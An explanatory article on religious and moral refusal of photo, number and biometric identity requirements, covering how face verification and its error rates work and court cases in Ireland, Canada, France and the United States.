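# Conscientious refusal of digital and biometric identification for essential services

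## What identity checks demand and what people refuse

Conscientious refusal of identification means refusing to meet an identity requirement because doing so would violate a sincere religious or moral conviction. The requirement may be a photograph on a driving licence, a national number, a fingerprint scan at work or a face scan in a banking app. States and firms set these requirements to prevent fraud and to make sure the right person gets the money or service. Since the 1990s, they have moved much of the checking from paper and clerks to databases, and more recently to trained models. At each stage, some people have refused, and courts, legislatures and employers have responded in very different ways.

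In January 2016 Ireland's Department of Social Protection stopped paying a woman in her seventies her pension of €166 a week because she would not register for a Public Services Card. Officials had already visited her at home and checked her details, including her marriage certificate. The Irish Times reported in *Woman’s pension cut after she refuses to get public services card* that she offered to take the card if officials could show her that it was mandatory, but nobody did. Ministers insisted that the card was not "compulsory", but the department held that claimants had to satisfy the minister of their identity and that registering was the only way to do so. This comes close to de facto compulsion, in which people cannot in practice avoid a system that is legally optional.

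*Woman’s pension to be restored in public services card row*, in The Irish Times, reports that a higher-level appeal restored her pension with more than €15,000 in arrears, apparently because the department had not followed proper procedures. She still declined to register. She reportedly refused because of doubts about the law, not religion or conscience, so she is not strictly a conscientious refuser, though one would have faced the same consequence. *Teacher denied access to social welfare after breaking her ankle*, in the Irish Examiner, reports that a languages teacher who refused the card spent seven weeks without income after her injury. The department told The Irish Times that it did not collect figures on how many people had lost payments in this way.

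### What a check can demand

The Irish registration required a photograph, a signature, proof of identity and address, and answers to security questions, according to records of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament. The department's software also turned the photograph into a biometric template, a numerical summary of a face, finger, hand or voice that a system stores and compares. By 2021 the department held face templates for 70% of the population, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025). The commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, also found that the department had not given people sufficiently transparent information about the registration.

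People object to different parts of an identity check. A photograph is a likeness that anyone can look at. A number identifies one person's record and lets officials link separate databases. A document must be carried and may contain a chip. A fingerprint or face scan measures the body, and a face can't be replaced like a lost card. An app requires a smartphone and usually an account with a private company, and many apps also require a face scan.

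Around 2010, some 7,000 Christians in the Indian state of Mizoram boycotted the census because they associated it with the Unique Identification project, which became the biometric identity number Aadhaar. Refusers interviewed for Open's *In Mizoram, the Omen* disagreed about what was wrong with the project. Kapzuala, an evangelist, accepted the census but refused to give biometric details or take a number. Hmingropuia, a campaign leader, objected only to the number. T Pachhinga, a retired railway constable who was happy to pose for a photograph, believed the card itself would mark him for the Beast. Dropping the biometrics alone would have satisfied none of them, and dropping the number alone would have satisfied only Hmingropuia.

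The timing of the demand also matters. Enrolment first records a person's details or biometrics in an identity system, and authentication later checks that someone is the person who was enrolled. For someone who objects to the record itself, the harm is complete at enrolment, but someone who objects to surveillance may object more strongly as the checks accumulate.

### How face verification works

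According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), facial recognition covers both verifying and identifying a person from measurable features of the face. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether two images come from the same person, as when a bank compares a customer's selfie with a passport photograph.

1. Capture. A camera takes a new image of the face. Lighting, angle and distance affect everything that follows.
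2. Liveness test. Software checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. Some systems ask the user to blink or turn the head, while others analyse the image without giving instructions. A report by the US National Academies cautions that mechanisms for detecting impersonation, for example with a silicone mask, do not always work and can contribute to errors.
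3. Template. A neural network converts the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers have trained the network beforehand on pairs of photographs, adjusting its internal values so that two pictures of one person come out as similar and pictures of two people as different.
4. Similarity score. The system compares the new template with the enrolled one and produces a single number. A common measure treats the two lists as vectors x and y and takes the cosine of the angle between them, s = (x · y) / (|x| |y|), which approaches 1 as the templates become alike.
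5. Threshold. The operator has chosen a cutoff, t, in advance.
6. Accept or reject. If s is at least t, the system accepts the person. If it is lower, the system rejects them.

Two kinds of error can follow. In a false match the system accepts the wrong person, and in a false non-match it rejects the right one. Both rates depend on the cutoff:

- false match rate = probability that s ≥ t, given two different people
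- false non-match rate = probability that s < t, given the same person twice

Raising t reduces the first probability but increases the second, because a higher threshold rejects more impostors and more genuine users. Reducing both requires a better model or better photographs.

Choosing the cutoff is therefore a policy decision, and people can choose badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition system at its default cutoff of 80%, and the system falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that it recommended a cutoff of 99% for law enforcement.

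Face recognition is now highly accurate under good conditions. As of 30 March 2026, the best commercial system tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) missed one genuine pair of mugshots in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. The same system missed about one genuine match in 30 when comparing new images from a kiosk with stored visa photographs. An office running 100,000 checks a month would wrongly turn away about 200 people at the first rate and more than 3,000 at the second, before any second attempts.

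Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches a gallery of faces for the one in front of the camera. Agencies can use it at enrolment to catch a person registering twice under different names. Each extra face in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. If one comparison has a false match rate f, and the comparisons are independent, a search through N strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. For f of one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million, that is about 80%. Operators use stricter cutoffs to reduce false matches, and the best systems are accurate on clean images. In a NIST test on 1.6 million mugshots, the leading system made a false identification in roughly one search in 300 and missed about one true match in 2,000.

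Some objectors care more about the difference between the two tasks than about the error rates. A one-to-one check needs a single stored template, which can stay on the person's own card or phone, while a one-to-many search needs a gallery of everyone's faces.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST found fairly small differences in false non-matches and much larger ones in false matches. With the top system of March 2025, false matches were 358 times as common for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. These groups are an extreme pair, and the estimates for small groups are noisy. The chief scientist of one leading face recognition company said that in practice the gap between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. In an identity check, a high false match rate means weaker protection against an impostor who resembles the account holder.

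### When a model decides instead of a clerk

In an AI-mediated identity check, a trained model such as a face matcher or fraud scorer decides, or strongly influences, whether a person is accepted. A clerk who doubts a photograph can ask a question, look at a second document or fetch a supervisor. A model only returns a score, which is compared with a cutoff chosen by someone who is not present. The person turned away gets no reason they could dispute, and may not even see the score. A face matcher also has to measure the face, whereas a clerk only looks at it, and some people refuse to have their faces measured.

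Officials have a serious case for the change. By some of the evidence the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, current systems recognise faces more accurately than the typical person, and human reviewers are worse at recognising faces from races other than their own. The Irish department said, according to the national broadcaster RTÉ, that its registration process had directly reduced identity fraud and improved service for millions of people. That is the department's own assessment, but reducing fraud is a legitimate aim because fraud takes money from the budget that pays honest claimants.

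Having a clerk check the machine's results does not solve much by itself. People miss many of the machine's mistakes, since both tend to make errors on the same difficult images, and adding a weaker human judgement sometimes lowers accuracy. A clerk comparing the same two photographs is therefore a poor fallback channel, meaning another way to prove identity and get the same service. Paper records, or the word of somebody who knows the claimant, give the office different evidence.

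### The grounds of refusal

The Second Commandment forbids making a "graven image, or any likeness" of things in heaven or on earth (Exodus 20:4). Most Jews and Christians read this as a ban on idols. Some Hutterites and Amish, members of Anabaptist farming communities, believe it also covers photographs of people and refuse to be photographed. They object only to the likeness, so they may accept a number, a signature or conceivably a fingerprint. A face template is a harder case because the system has to take a picture to make it, even though the template itself is not a picture anyone could look at.

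Another refusal comes from Revelation 13:16-18, in which a beast whose number is 666 makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or forehead, without which nobody may buy or sell. *In the Beginning Was the Word… and in the End the Number?* (Knorre and Murashova, 2021) traces how Orthodox fundamentalists found that number in the dividing lines of barcodes in the late 1990s and then turned against Russian taxpayer numbers. Some clergy withheld communion from parishioners who had accepted one. The Russian church's Holy Synod opposed that practice and rejected the claim that the numbers were the stamp of Antichrist, though it also wanted believers to have a choice of registration methods. Activists then began to call the taxpayer number a step towards the stamp, a claim that is harder to refute because nothing about the present number can count against it.

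In July 2026 the Namibian government responded to fears linking its new identity cards to the mark of the beast by explaining that their chip is the same technology as in bank cards, as Josef (2026) reported in *Govt dismisses 'mark of the beast' conspiracies over e-IDs*. This may reassure people who are afraid of the chip itself, but it would have done little for Hmingropuia in Mizoram. He did not mind having a number on his driving licence, but he was troubled by a multi-purpose card that people would need in order to buy and sell property. He read the prophecy as a warning about control over trade, so he thought an identifier resembled the mark more closely as more services came to depend on it. Most Christians in Mizoram found this ridiculous, and the Presbyterian Synod there issued a statement against it.

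Other believers object to the state's claims over a person, whatever the technology. Russian activists cite 1 Chronicles 21, in which God punishes Israel after King David orders a count of the people. Valery Filimonov, an Orthodox writer and engineer who founded a movement against personal codes, argues that biometrics amount to a claim to omniscience, which belongs to God alone. He also objects that an insurance number is a "digital name" that displaces the believer's Christian name and, with it, the link to a patron saint. Officials will find this kind of objection the hardest to accommodate, because a different card or a better camera would not resolve it and no welfare office can pay a pension without keeping some record of the pensioner.

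A person may refuse on secular grounds of conscience, believing that the state has no right to measure the body, or that taking part in mass surveillance is wrong even for someone with nothing to hide. The history of the Irish card gives this some support. In 2016 it became a requirement for first-time passport applicants, then for citizenship and later for driver theory tests. In 2025 the Data Protection Commission found that the department had not identified a valid lawful basis for collecting the face templates, and fined it €550,000. However, the regulator did not object to the registration in principle and found no evidence of inadequate security. The department went to the High Court the next month to overturn the decision, as Irish Legal News reported in *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*.

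Objectors often combine these grounds. Knorre and Murashova found that Russian religious activists had increasingly adopted the language of human rights, complaining of discrimination and demanding paper alternatives. In 2020 the Synod also voiced concern that automated decision-making may infringe people's rights. The two scholars think activists adopted this language partly to become less marginal, which may be true, but believers can also sincerely fear both the Antichrist and data leaks.

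### Those who will not and those who cannot

Other people fail identity checks even though they don't object to them. Manual work may have worn down their fingerprints, they may not own a smartphone, or a fire may have destroyed their birth certificate. Some complete every step and are still rejected, usually without warning, because the system fails to match them to their own biometric record, an error called a false non-match.

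People who cannot comply with identity checks generally rely on disability and equality law, or on a right to have errors corrected. People who refuse rely on freedom of conscience and must usually explain their objections. Officials worry mostly about the cost of helping people who cannot comply, but they worry that concessions to people who refuse might attract fraudsters who pretend to have scruples.

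People who refuse an identity check and people who cannot complete one can both end up without the service, but the difference between them matters when choosing a remedy. An exemption releases people from a rule if they show a qualifying objection, so it does not help a labourer whose fingertips are too worn to scan. A general alternative is a second route that anyone can use without giving a reason. It serves both groups, but not people who object to having any record at all.

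### The legal tests

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both give absolute protection to holding a belief, but they let states limit acting on it, which the treaties call manifesting a belief. Any limit must be set out in law and be necessary for public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. Neither article lists fraud prevention or administrative convenience, so a government has to argue that its identity rule serves one of the listed aims.

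Courts in many countries judge whether a limit on a right is acceptable by testing its proportionality: whether it serves a proper aim, whether it is needed for that aim, and whether its harms outweigh its benefits. Disputes over identification tend to centre on whether the rule is needed. If a paper document would establish identity nearly as well, the objector can argue that a scan is unnecessary. The government's best answer is that fraudsters use whichever route has the weakest checks, so allowing one weak route defeats the security of the others. The European Court of Human Rights also gives national authorities some latitude in these judgements, known as the margin of appreciation.

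Strict scrutiny, the American test, is more demanding. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Since a 1990 decision, the US Supreme Court has generally not applied this test to neutral laws that bind everyone. But in 1993 Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which applies it to federal action that substantially burdens a person's religious exercise. Under that statute the government must justify applying the rule to the particular objector, not just having the rule in general.

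A court first has to decide whether the belief is sincere, not whether it is theologically true. The US Supreme Court laid down this principle in 1944, and courts elsewhere broadly share it. Pachhinga's wife, his children and the rest of his church all thought he had misread the Bible, but under this rule their view would not defeat his claim. His conduct would count in his favour, because he expected to lose his pension, banking and medical treatment and had transferred everything he had into his wife's name. Kapzuala carried a numbered voter's card and would not explain why that number was different. He could expect harder questions, though inconsistency alone does not prove a belief insincere.

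Legal protection is less consistent for secular objectors than for religious ones. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 18 as covering non-religious beliefs, and the European Court protects convictions of sufficient "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A settled moral objection to biometric surveillance might meet that test, but a mere dislike of cameras would not. The American statute protects only the exercise of religion, so someone in the United States who refuses a face scan on purely secular grounds will usually have to rely on privacy law instead.

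## Compulsory photographs: Hutterites in Canada and Sikhs in France

Alberta began putting photographs on driving licences in 1974, but for 29 years the registrar could grant religious objectors a non-photo licence, called Condition Code G. When the province abolished this exemption in May 2003, there were 453 of these licences, and Hutterites held about 250 of them. One Hutterite colony sued, won twice, and then lost four to three at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009).

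### The exemption and the new database

The province wanted every driver's photograph in a new database so that it could fight identity theft. Criminals were using driving licences as breeder documents, which help a person obtain other false papers. When someone renewed a licence, software would compare the new photograph with the one on file. It would also compare new applicants' photographs with all those in the database to find people who already held a licence under another name. Joseph Pendleton, who ran the province's special investigations unit, acknowledged that the software could not determine whether two photographs showed the same person. It produced a shortlist of possible matches for an investigator to check.

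Wilson Colony, near Lethbridge, went to court after police fined a member who had no valid photo licence, according to The Western Producer's *Hutterites need photo ID* (2009). Its members believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to willingly have their photograph taken, and anyone who did so might have to stand during services as censure. The colony tried to be self-sufficient, but it depended on vehicles to sell its produce, fight fires and get medical care each week for its 48 children and eight diabetics.

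As a compromise, the province offered either to print the photograph on the licence and seal the licence in an envelope that the holder never had to open, or to leave the photograph off the licence and keep it only in the database. Both options required members to be photographed, which the colony believed was sinful. The colony proposed instead that no photograph be taken and that its members' licences be stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes".

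In 2006 the trial judge, Justice LoVecchio, thought the stamp would meet both sides' needs, because an impostor could do little with a stamped licence. In 2007 Alberta's Court of Appeal also found for the colony, by two to one. Justice Conrad said the exemption had run for nearly 30 years with no evidence of harm. Justice Slatter, dissenting, said the colony objected only to photographs taken voluntarily, and suggested that state compulsion would make the religious disobedience much less serious. That argument was awkward for the province, because the Supreme Court majority later upheld the rule partly on the view that the law compelled nobody to be photographed.

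### How the majority upheld the rule

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, applied the Oakes test, the Canadian form of proportionality, named after a 1986 case. In addition to the usual questions of aim, need and balance, it requires the rule to be rationally connected to its aim. McLachlin thought courts should allow governments some leeway, since much of what a modern state regulates could offend someone's sincere belief.

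She defined the province's aim narrowly, as protecting the licensing system from identity theft rather than preventing identity theft everywhere.

To establish a rational connection, the province only had to show that it was reasonable to suppose the rule might help. Its evidence described two ways of abusing non-photo licences. One person could hold several licences under different names, as long as no more than one carried a photograph. An impostor could also renew or replace an objector's licence, because the office had no photograph of the objector to check against the impostor's face.

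The court rejected the photo-free licence as a less restrictive means. McLachlin accepted that an alternative need not serve the government's aim equally well, so long as it did so "in a real and substantial manner", but she thought the stamped licence did not. The stamp might stop a thief from using the card to obtain other documents, but someone could still assume the holder's identity and produce a forged licence, and officials would have no photograph to check it against. The colony argued that the added risk would be small because few people would ask for an exemption. McLachlin replied that this conceded some added risk, and she left its size to the final stage of the test.

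She also rejected the lower courts' use of reasonable accommodation. Under this duty in human rights law, an employer must adjust its rules for an individual worker unless doing so would cause undue hardship. She reasoned that an employer can negotiate with one employee, but a legislature makes rules for the whole public and can't tailor them to every belief.

The outcome therefore depended on the final weighing of benefits and harms. McLachlin admitted that nobody could say exactly how much fraud an exemption would cause, but held that a government need not wait for proof before it acts. On the harms, she found that the colony's members still had a meaningful choice to follow their religion, because they could hire people with licences or arrange other transport to town. The colony had not explained why this was impossible or given evidence that it would cost too much. She called driving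 on highways a privilege and placed the harm "at the less serious end of the scale".

McLachlin was stricter about the colony's evidence than about the province's. She held the lack of evidence on transport costs against the Hutterites but did not require Alberta to estimate the fraud it expected to prevent, although the government bore the burden of justification. Expense was also not the only drawback of hiring drivers. ABlawg's *Controlling Entry into the Marketplace* (2009), a commentary from the University of Calgary's law faculty, cites two scholars' 1960 prediction that Hutterites would survive because they controlled their own entry into the marketplace. A colony that needs outside drivers to reach its customers or doctors has given up some of that control.

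### The dissents and the numbers

Justice Rosalie Abella accepted that the province had an important aim and that photographs helped to achieve it. But every compromise the province offered involved taking a photograph, so in her view the rule extinguished the Hutterites' right. She thought the benefits were "slight and largely hypothetical". The exemption had caused no demonstrated harm in 29 years, and more than 700,000 Albertans were not in the database because they had no driving licence, so adding about 250 Hutterites would make little difference. She also noted that Albertans proved their identity with birth certificates, social insurance cards and health cards, not all of which carried a photograph.

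Justice Louis LeBel agreed with her. He thought McLachlin had treated the government's aim as beyond question, so that no alternative could count as reasonable unless it achieved the aim in full. In his view, a court should also ask how far the aim itself ought to go. He denied that a driving licence was a privilege, because anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to one, and he objected to telling farmers to rely on taxis and rented trucks. Justice Morris Fish agreed with both of them.

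McLachlin replied that Abella had made the wrong comparison by pointing to the 700,000 Albertans without licences. The province was protecting its licensing system, she said, and those people were outside it. If their absence defeated the security argument, Alberta would have to photograph every resident before it could protect its licences, which would be worse for the Hutterites.

This is partly right, because nobody can fraudulently renew the licence of a person who has never had one. But an impostor can apply for a first licence in that person's name, and the face search will catch him only if his own face is already on file. The 700,000 people without licences therefore left a gap in the licensing system itself, even on the majority's narrow definition of the aim.

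Alberta also had only 453 non-photo licences. If criminals misused one in a hundred of them each year, the province would have had four or five extra cases. That rate is only an illustration, since the province offered no estimate. The facial recognition search would also have missed some duplicate applications. Even the leading system in the NIST mugshot test, which missed about one true match in 2,000, would fail to recognise about 500 people if a million drivers each applied for a second licence. That is more than the number of non-photo licences in Alberta, and the software available in 2003 was almost certainly worse.

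The province's best reply is that criminals could find out about an exemption and aim for it, whereas they cannot tell whose face the software will miss. But they would still have to convince the registrar that they qualified. Pendleton's only example of a problem was a man who claimed a commitment to native spirituality, and the registrar had turned him down. The clean record of 29 years is weaker evidence than Abella suggested, because identity theft had grown a great deal since 1974 and the province had no face search to detect duplicates.

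Officials also feared that the exemption would grow. After the colony's first win in 2006, a ministry spokeswoman said that other groups might come forward, according to Peaceful Societies, a site hosted by the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. The Court of Appeal thought many requests unlikely, and the figure of 453 licences after 29 years suggests that it was right. Nebraska had to accommodate a similar objector after Quaring v. Peterson (1984), but the Canadian judges argued mainly from Alberta's own figures. I think the dissenters had the stronger case on those figures, because Alberta showed that abuse was possible but not that it would be common or hard to contain.

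The Supreme Court refused to rehear the case in October 2009 and gave no reasons, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies at the University of Alberta. Religion News Service's *Hutterites refuse to comply with photos on licenses* then reported from Three Hills, another colony in the dispute, which had roughly 100 members and 20 drivers. Its manager, Sam Wurz, said they would drive without licences and go to jail if necessary. Peaceful Societies reported that many of them were already driving without licences. The rule had failed to get those drivers photographed and had left them without valid licences, in a system that exists to keep unqualified people off the roads.

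The province also rejected a suggestion that the colonies' drivers give fingerprints instead. Stored fingerprints would have let officials check that the person renewing a licence was its original holder, and detect anyone who held two non-photo licences. They could not have revealed that an objector also held an ordinary licence unless Alberta fingerprinted all its other drivers too. Fingerprints would therefore have addressed much, but not all, of the majority's concern. The judges had considered only the stamped licence and the province's own proposals.

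### Turbans in French identity photographs

Observant Sikh men cover their heads in public as a religious duty. Unlike the Hutterites, the Sikhs who challenged France were willing to be photographed, but they objected to a rule requiring them to be bareheaded in the photograph.

Shingara Mann Singh, a French citizen and the applicant in *Mann Singh v. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008), lost his driving licence in an armed robbery. French officials had renewed it in 1987, 1992 and 1998 with photographs of him in a turban, but in 2004 they refused to issue a replacement with a similar photograph. On 5 December 2005 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in his favour, finding that the interior ministry had no power to set photograph rules for driving licences. The next day the transport ministry issued a circular with the same requirement that drivers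 be photographed bareheaded, and officials refused him again.

In 2006 the Conseil d'État upheld the new circular. It held that officials could end their earlier tolerance because forgery had increased, and that removing a turban for a photograph was only an occasional demand. The Strasbourg court accepted that the rule interfered with religious freedom, but thought that police needed bareheaded photographs to identify drivers at the roadside and that the details of such checks fell within France's margin of appreciation. The judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible, without asking the French government to respond. In a statement republished by SikhNet, Mann Singh said afterwards that he had no passport or driving licence, and that his bank would not accept his old identity card and had refused him a loan.

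Three years later, the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who hear complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, reached the opposite conclusion in *Ranjit Singh v. France* (2011). Singh, an Indian refugee, had lived in France with a residence permit since 1992. The permit photograph showed him in his turban, but when he tried to renew it in 2002, officials insisted on a bare head. He told the committee that without the permit he had lost free public health care, housing benefit and unemployment benefit. France replied that some help, including state medical assistance, did not depend on legal residence, and that he had brought the situation on himself.

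The committee accepted that France needed to check that the holder of a permit was its rightful owner. But it found that France had not explained why a turban would make Ranjit Singh harder to identify, since he always wore one and it left most of his face visible, or how a bareheaded photograph would prevent forgery. The committee also found that the burden would continue after he removed his turban once for the camera, because the photograph would keep showing him without it and officials might order him to take it off again to compare him with the picture. It concluded that France had violated his freedom of religion.

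Mann Singh had filed his own complaint with the UN Human Rights Committee in December 2008. Officials had issued him several passports with photographs of him in a turban, but refused to renew his passport in 2005. The committee followed its earlier reasoning and found another violation (*Communication No. 1928/2010*, 2013). Strasbourg Observers (2013), a blog on European human rights law, remarked that it was unusual for one applicant to take almost the same claim to two human rights bodies.

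The Strasbourg court and the UN committee reached different results mostly because the committee required France to prove more. Once the court had accepted that checks on drivers were necessary, it left the choice of method to France. The committee asked what a bareheaded photograph added to identity checks, and France had no specific answer. The wording of the two treaties does not explain the difference, since France argued that their articles on religious freedom were so similar that Mann Singh should lose again. Nor does the type of document, since France said that passports needed especially strict security.

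France's best argument was that a flat rule treats everyone alike and spares officials from judging whether each hat, scarf or turban hides too much of a face. Mann Singh replied that other countries manage with written guidance. The United States, for instance, accepts religious head coverings that cast no shadow on the face and leave the forehead clear. He also said that France admitted foreigners whose passports showed them with covered heads. If that is right, border officials were already comparing such photographs with travellers' faces, and it is hard to see why they could not do the same for a French citizen.

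In both cases the committee told France to reconsider the man's application, review its rules and prevent similar violations, and asked it to report on its measures within 180 days. Fabián Salvioli, a member of the committee, warned in 2011 that France might review the rule and keep it. He wanted the committee to state explicitly that France must remove the word "bareheaded". The committee's views do not bind a state as a Strasbourg judgment does, so the remedy for both men depended on the French government. The published views do not record its reply.

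### When a database is meant to hold everyone

Sikhs who wear turbans in their photographs still have their faces on file. Mann Singh even suggested biometric checks as a less intrusive way to prevent fraud. The Hutterites could not offer a similar compromise because they objected to being in the database at all. Their case therefore tested the universality argument, which holds that one exception weakens the whole database.

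The argument has some logic. A face search that finds no match shows that an applicant has no other licence only if every licence holder is on file. Exempting 250 drivers makes that conclusion a little less certain for all other drivers, which would not happen if the province excused 250 people from a fee.

But if completeness is itself the aim, any exemption defeats it, even if few people use it and little fraud follows. According to the summary in the Asper Centre's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, because the government wanted photographs of all drivers, no less restrictive alternative existed. A government could justify almost any compulsory register in this way. LeBel's approach avoids this problem by letting a court ask what completeness is for. If the purpose is to reduce fraud, the government must estimate how much fraud an exemption would allow and consider whether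 fingerprints, closer checks at renewal or a limit on the number of exemptions would reduce it.

McLachlin's reasoning also gives governments less support than the result suggests. She found the burden tolerable because the colony could hire drivers, but a pensioner can't hire someone to be identified in her place. McLachlin said the harm becomes very serious when a government programme is compulsory or a law leaves believers with no meaningful choice. She also warned that governments should not use broad regulatory powers to turn a limited licensing scheme into "a de facto universal identification system" beyond the legislature's oversight, though she thought Alberta had not done so.

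As a database approaches full coverage, the security argument for refusing exemptions gets stronger, but the argument that people can choose to go without enrolling gets weaker. In Alberta, the 700,000 people without licences left a large gap in the database, but they also showed that people could live without one. If nearly everyone has enrolled because wages, benefits and bank accounts depend on it, each missing person stands out more, and officials have a better case that an exemption would attract fraud. But someone who refuses may then lose an income as well as the right to drive, and a court could no longer call the burden minor for the reasons McLachlin gave.

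## Social Security numbers and birth records in the United States

The United States has no national identity card, but the Social Security number serves many of the same purposes. The federal government introduced the number in 1936 to record workers' earnings for their pensions. Federal rules later required people to supply it for welfare benefits, professional licences and commercial driving permits, and the government also asks passport applicants for it. Some Christians refuse the number because they believe it is the mark of the beast, and a few other people refuse it for different religious reasons. American courts have decided their cases mostly on whether the rule requires the objector to do something and whether a state or the federal government imposes it.

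### Frances Quaring's driving licence

The law on refusing Social Security numbers grew partly out of a dispute over a driving licence photograph. Frances Quaring, who lived in rural Nebraska, believed that the Second Commandment forbade likenesses of anything in creation. She had no television and no photographs of her wedding or family, and she removed food labels that had pictures or blacked the pictures out. She belonged to no organised church and had reached this view mainly through her own study of the Bible, though the Pentecostals she worshipped with did not share it. Nebraska refused her a licence without a photograph, although she needed to drive to manage a herd of cattle, help run a thousand-acre farm and work as a bookkeeper ten miles away.

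In *Quaring v. Peterson* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Quaring. Judge Bright, writing for the majority, accepted that police need to identify motorists quickly. But Nebraska already issued learner's permits, farm machinery permits and several other licences without photographs, so he doubted that exempting Quaring would do much harm. State officials also warned that staff at 95 testing centres would have to judge people's sincerity and might end up granting exemptions on demand. Bright replied that few people would ask for one, and that few of those could show, as Quaring had, that they kept no pictures at all.

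Judge Fagg, dissenting, thought that learner drivers and other restricted permit holders were a poor comparison with ordinary motorists. He had a point about roadside checks, because a licence without a photograph shows that the named person may drive but not that the holder is that person. Bright offered no substitute for the photograph and relied on the small number of people involved. That argument was safer in Nebraska in 1984 than in Alberta two decades later, because Nebraska had no face search to protect and a missing photograph made only Quaring's own licence less reliable.

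The U.S. Supreme Court split four to four in *Jensen v. Quaring* (1985), with Justice Lewis Powell taking no part, which left the lower court's ruling for Quaring in place but set no precedent. McGreal's *The Unpublished Free Exercise Opinion in Jensen v. Quaring* describes Justice Harry Blackmun's private papers, which show that five justices had first voted against her. Chief Justice Warren Burger drafted an opinion holding that a neutral rule for all licence applicants needed no compelling justification. Blackmun then changed his vote, telling Burger that Nebraska's case was very weak on the record and that "the facts another time might be stronger."

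Objectors could lose even when a court applied Bright's balancing test. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Slabaugh* (1988) describes a trial court that used the test and decided that public safety outweighed a man's religious objection to being photographed.

### Bowen v. Roy: who uses the number and who supplies it

Burger soon heard another case, brought by Stephen Roy, a Pennsylvania man of Abenaki descent. Roy and his elder daughter had Social Security numbers, but he had since come to believe that the government's use of a unique number robs a person's spirit, and he wanted to protect his younger daughter, Little Bird of the Snow. In 1982 Pennsylvania stopped her cash and medical assistance because he would not supply a number for her. The family, which lived close to subsistence, lost $66 a month. The trial judge asked whether officials could derive a number from the sound of her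 name. Roy saw "a lot of good" in the idea but turned it down because the number would still single her out.

On the last day of the trial, a federal official looked up Roy's daughter and found that she already had a Social Security number. Her mother had signed an application in the hospital after the birth but did not remember doing so. The parents had sent the card back, and the Social Security Administration had told Roy that the number would stay "dormant". Roy then testified that the number would harm his daughter's spirit only if the government used it.

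In *Roy v. Cohen* (1984), the trial judge, Muir, agreed with the government that welfare offices need unique numbers. Between five and ten per cent of payments in the two main programmes were wrong, and the Social Security computers listed 55,036 people with the surname Roy, 32 of them called Stephen. But the state's welfare computer listed nobody else called Little Bird of the Snow. Staff could find her file and compare it with other records by using her full name, birth date and parents' names. Muir found that exempting her would require no changes to the computers and no separate spending, only a little extra staff time. He barred the federal government from using her number and ordered officials not to deny her benefits for lack of it before she turned 16.

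The Supreme Court set that order aside in *Bowen v. Roy* in 1986. The opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, separate two questions that the trial court had treated as one.

| Question | For the government | For the parents | Did not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the government use a number it already holds? | 8: Burger, Powell, Rehnquist, Blackmun, Stevens, O'Connor, Brennan, Marshall | 1: White | None |
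| May it deny benefits because the parents will not supply the number? | 3: Burger, Powell, Rehnquist | 5: O'Connor, Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun, White | 1: Stevens |

Burger wrote for the Court on the first question. He reasoned that the First Amendment protects people from certain kinds of compulsion but does not let them dictate how the government runs its own offices. Roy could no more object to the government's internal use of a number than to "the size or color of the Government's filing cabinets".

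On the second question Burger spoke for only three justices. He thought denying a benefit intrudes much less on religion than a criminal penalty does, so the government needed only a reasonable rule serving a legitimate public interest. He also rejected Muir's view that the family's honesty made fraud unlikely. The government wanted a system that resists fraud whoever applies, and it could not get one by trusting applicants who seem honest.

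Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that preventing welfare fraud was a compelling aim. But she cited Muir's findings that other details could identify the girl's file, and concluded that exempting the girl and a "handful" of similar objectors would not measurably weaken fraud prevention. Blackmun and White agreed that the Court's earlier rulings entitled the parents to an exemption from supplying the number.

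Five justices thus agreed with the parents on the law, but their votes did not produce a binding ruling. Blackmun wanted the lower court to decide first whether the dispute was still live, since the government now had the number and could fill it in itself. The government told the Court that the Social Security Administration assigns numbers to people who must have one but won't apply, and that its staff can sign the form in place of a religious objector. Blackmun observed that officials had offered the Roys no such accommodation and had instead cut off the child's benefits.

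### Neutral rules and the statute of 1993

Burger's view of the second question prevailed four years later. *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) concerned two men who had lost their jobs for using peyote in a Native American religious ceremony and could not get unemployment benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that a neutral law that applies to everyone needs no special justification when it happens to burden religion. He explained why earlier claimants had won by borrowing Burger's argument that their states had already considered each person's reasons for being out of work. McGreal notes that Burger had used much of the same reasoning in his unpublished draft against Quaring.

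Under *Smith*, a state that already makes individual exceptions still needs a compelling reason to refuse one for religious hardship. Later cases extended this to rules that treat comparable secular conduct more favourably than religious conduct. Quaring might still have a claim today, because Nebraska let several groups drive without photographs. The Roys would find it much harder to win, since Congress had written no exceptions into the rule on numbers.

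Congress restored strict scrutiny in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, or RFRA. In 1997 the Supreme Court limited the statute to federal action, though about half the states have similar laws.

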